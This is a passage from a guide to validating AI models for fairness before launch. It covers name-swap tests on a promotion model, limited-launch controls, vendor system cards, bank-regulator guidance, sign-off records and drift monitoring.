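The net effect was 2.6 points for pronouns and is 1.3 points for names. The employer can't conclude from this that the model has improved by half, because it never measured the effect of names before masking the pronouns.

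A better objection is that the name swap may have been one of several tests. If five were planned, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.01, so 0.016 is not significant. The model still isn't ready to launch, because the employer has to show that the net effect is at most one point, and the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.2.

Treating employees worse because they have a woman's name is disparate treatment under the law, so there is no permitted route by which the name could affect the recommendation. If 4,000 women are reviewed each year, a net effect of 1.3 percentage points means about 52 fewer recommendations for promotion a year. The decision is again to fix the model and retest it.

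The developer trains the model on pairs of reviews that differ only in the name and have the same correct answer. On 1,000 new reviews with names that the developer didn't use, the split is 10 to 9. The net effect is 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8, which is within the limit.

That is a good result, but it concerns only names, and opposite effects in different departments could still be cancelling out. The employer therefore runs several more checks, with these invented results:

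| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect clues such as a men's football team, 1,000 reviews | 16 flips against women, 12 against men; interval −0.5 to 1.3 points | Inconclusive |
| The same clues, 4,000 reviews | 61 against women, 49 against men; interval −0.1 to 0.7 points | Pass |
| Name swap in engineering, 2,000 reviews | 22 against women, 17 against men; interval −0.3 to 0.8 points | Pass |
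| Name swap in human resources, 2,000 reviews | 18 against women, 21 against men; interval −0.7 to 0.4 points | Pass |
| Agreement with senior managers who read the reviews without names | 81% before the new training, 80% after, and similar for men and women | Pass |
| Longer harmless rewordings | 4.0% of recommendations flip; the limit is 3% | Fail |

The agreement check is there because a model that promoted nobody would pass every swap test. According to the last row, the model no longer seems to favour men but still depends too much on a manager's wording.

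This is a reasonable case for a launch with limits. The employer runs each review through the model in three wordings. If the three recommendations differ, the promotion panel gets the review without a recommendation. Otherwise the panel sees the model's recommendation, but only after each member has written down a view, since people tend to go along with a recommendation they have already seen. The arrangement lasts for one promotion round, and then someone has to approve it again.

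Bank regulators have terms for this kind of control. In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), "human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Promotions need approval beforehand because a missed promotion is hard to correct later.

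None of these checks shows whether the reviews themselves are fair. If managers describe the same work as "brilliant" for men and "diligent" for women, a model that ignores names will still carry that difference into its recommendations. The employer should compare how often the model recommends real men and women, and read a sample of reviews if the rates are far apart.

### What a vendor's system card can add

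The employer may have built this on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-5.6 both include an evaluation of "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the person using the model. The results in the GPT-5.5 card come from offline tests, not real use, unless otherwise noted.

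Anthropic checks for political bias with its "Paired Prompts" method, which compares a model's responses to matched requests from opposing political viewpoints. It has reported political-bias assessments for every model since February 2025. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs much like its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity.

These tests are useful, but an employer can't rely on them for a promotion decision. A chatbot that treats its users alike may still rank employees unequally, and "similar to previous models" doesn't help an employer that hasn't tested the previous models on performance reviews. The vendor also didn't test with the employer's prompt, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding ordinary company details to a prompt could bring back a bias that had seemed gone. A card is most useful for choosing which models to test.

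### The same split in a film-review classifier

Suppose a streaming service uses a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and shows viewers the share that are positive. A tester swaps the director's name between a man's and a woman's in 1,000 reviews. We'll use the same invented result as in the employer example, with 21 flips against women and 8 against men.

The effect is just as real and no better justified. But a film with 70% positive reviews would show about 69%, and nobody loses a job or a loan. If the service had set its limit at three points for this reason, the interval of 0.4 to 2.2 points would fall within it. The service could then launch the classifier and list the fault to be fixed in the next update.

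That approval covers showing a percentage to viewers. If the service later uses the scores to decide which films to fund, someone has to make the decision again, because a small but consistent tilt could cost women directors money across a whole catalogue. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and another bank regulator, warns that even a sound and accurate model can be high-risk if people misapply it. It advises further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use.

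According to the OCC's November framework, a simple rules-based program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Launch committees would do better to start with the model that can do the most harm, though they tend to give the most attention to the most impressive one.

### Who should decide

The person who signed the written standard should decide whether to launch, and should not be the developer or the manager who promised the launch date. That person also needs someone who will argue back. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and says it requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. For a swap test, that means someone who can spot a bad pair, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and whose objection can stop it.

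Standing is probably the hardest of these to arrange. A company can hire an outside expert, who will usually be more independent, but the launch team can ignore a consultant's report. The reviewer should therefore be able to raise concerns directly with someone senior to the head of the business unit.

People whom the model will affect should also advise on whether to launch it, though they don't have to sign off on the decision. NIST says in its AI Risk Management Framework that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy a system. Employees might know, for instance, that one department's managers all write reviews from the same template.

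No US regulator tells a lender how large a postcode effect it may accept. The April guidance is voluntary, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When it was issued, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

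The November framework is more relevant to language models, which the April guidance leaves out. According to Morrison Foerster, it describes accountable executives and approval at meaningful stages of a system's life, but it creates no new expectations for banks. NIST (2026) also released a draft successor to its own framework for public comment on 9 December 2026. For now, a company has to rely mostly on its own standard, which is one more reason to write it carefully.

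### Disagreement and deadlines

Disagreements about a launch are easier to settle once people know whether they disagree about the evidence or about what is acceptable. If the validator thinks the name effect is real and the developer thinks it is noise, they can agree on a further test and on what result would change each of their minds. If they disagree about whether property value is an acceptable route when past discrimination has lowered it, testing more pairs won't settle it. The person who signed the standard has to decide, and the record should include the losing argument in its author's own words.

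The model should stay out of use while a disagreement is unresolved. This rule could let any reviewer block a launch indefinitely. To limit that risk, the company can require an objector to name the part of the standard at stake and, for a factual dispute, a test that would resolve it. It can also set a deadline for the decision-maker to rule.

People facing a deadline are tempted to change the standard instead of the model. Suppose the promotion round starts in two weeks and the paired training will take four. The head of human resources proposes raising the limit on the net effect from one point to 2.5. The masked model, with its interval of 0.4 to 2.2, would then pass, but only because the limit changed. With 4,000 women a year, the new limit would permit a loss of about 100 recommendations a year. The employer should run this round as it did last year, without the model.

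Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but in its April guidance the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may require using it sooner. It advises the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A bank whose fraud model has stopped working might reasonably do this. This exception is for banks that haven't finished their checks, and it is a poor reason to launch a model that has failed one. A temporary approval should also have an end date, since it is easy to forget once the model is running.

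### What goes in the record

The record should let a stranger work out what the company knew, what it decided and why. For the unsecured-loan model, with invented details, it might read:

- Purpose: to approve or deny unsecured personal loans of up to $20,000. Nobody may use the model to set prices or to assess business loans.
- Version: the model without postcodes, with a full list of its inputs.
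- Standard: the head of consumer risk signed it before testing, and nobody has changed the limits since.
- Tests: 10,000 postcode pairs on the old version (310 and 110 flips) and 10,000 branch and area-code pairs on the new one (7 and 5). Reviewers rejected 340 pairs before seeing any results.
- Fix: the developers removed the postcode because it had no permitted route and added 0.002 to the AUC. They considered larger areas but found that these also predicted group membership.
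- Remaining risk: the approval ratio is 0.91, and combinations of other inputs may still reveal race. The head of consumer risk accepts this.
- Dissent: the head of lending would have kept the postcode for its accuracy.
- Decision: launch, with the date and the signature.
- Fallback: the previous scorecard, which staff can restore within a day.

The record should include both the failed version and the successful one. Otherwise, a later team might put the postcode back to gain 0.002 of AUC without knowing why it was removed.

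NIST calls all unmitigated risks "residual risk" and suggests noting which of them the organisation has accepted. It also recommends telling the organisations that acquire the system and the people who use it about these risks. In the employer's case, the promotion panel should know that 4% of the model's recommendations change when someone rewords the review.

### What reopens the decision

An approval applies to one model, in one setting, for one purpose. The company should test again when any of these changes:

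- The developers retrain the model, add an input or change the prompt.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model, even if the product's name stays the same.
- The company wants to use the model for a new product, region or group of people.
- A court or legislature changes the rules. A ruling in either of the lawsuits over Regulation B would count.
- Complaints come mostly from one group, or staff keep overriding the model for the same kind of applicant.
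- A figure that the company monitors crosses its limit.

The last of these catches what NIST calls drift, when a system's performance changes after launch even though nobody has changed the system. This could happen if people start moving between districts, or if managers begin using AI to write their reviews.

Monitoring limits have to allow for chance. Suppose the lender receives 5,000 minority-group and 20,000 majority-group applications each quarter, and the true approval ratio stays at 0.91. The measured ratio would still fall below 0.90 in about 28% of quarters, and a committee that met every time would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. With a quarterly limit of 0.87, a false alarm would occur about once in 200 quarters. If the true ratio fell back to 0.86, the lender would have about a 74% chance of noticing in any given quarter. A yearly check can pick up slower declines.

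The lender can also rerun the swaps themselves whenever it likes, which is an advantage over waiting for real applicants to be harmed.

Someone must also have the authority to switch the model off while the company investigates. The staff who would take over should practise with the fallback before they need it, because a lender's staff may forget how to use the old scorecard after a year of automated decisions.
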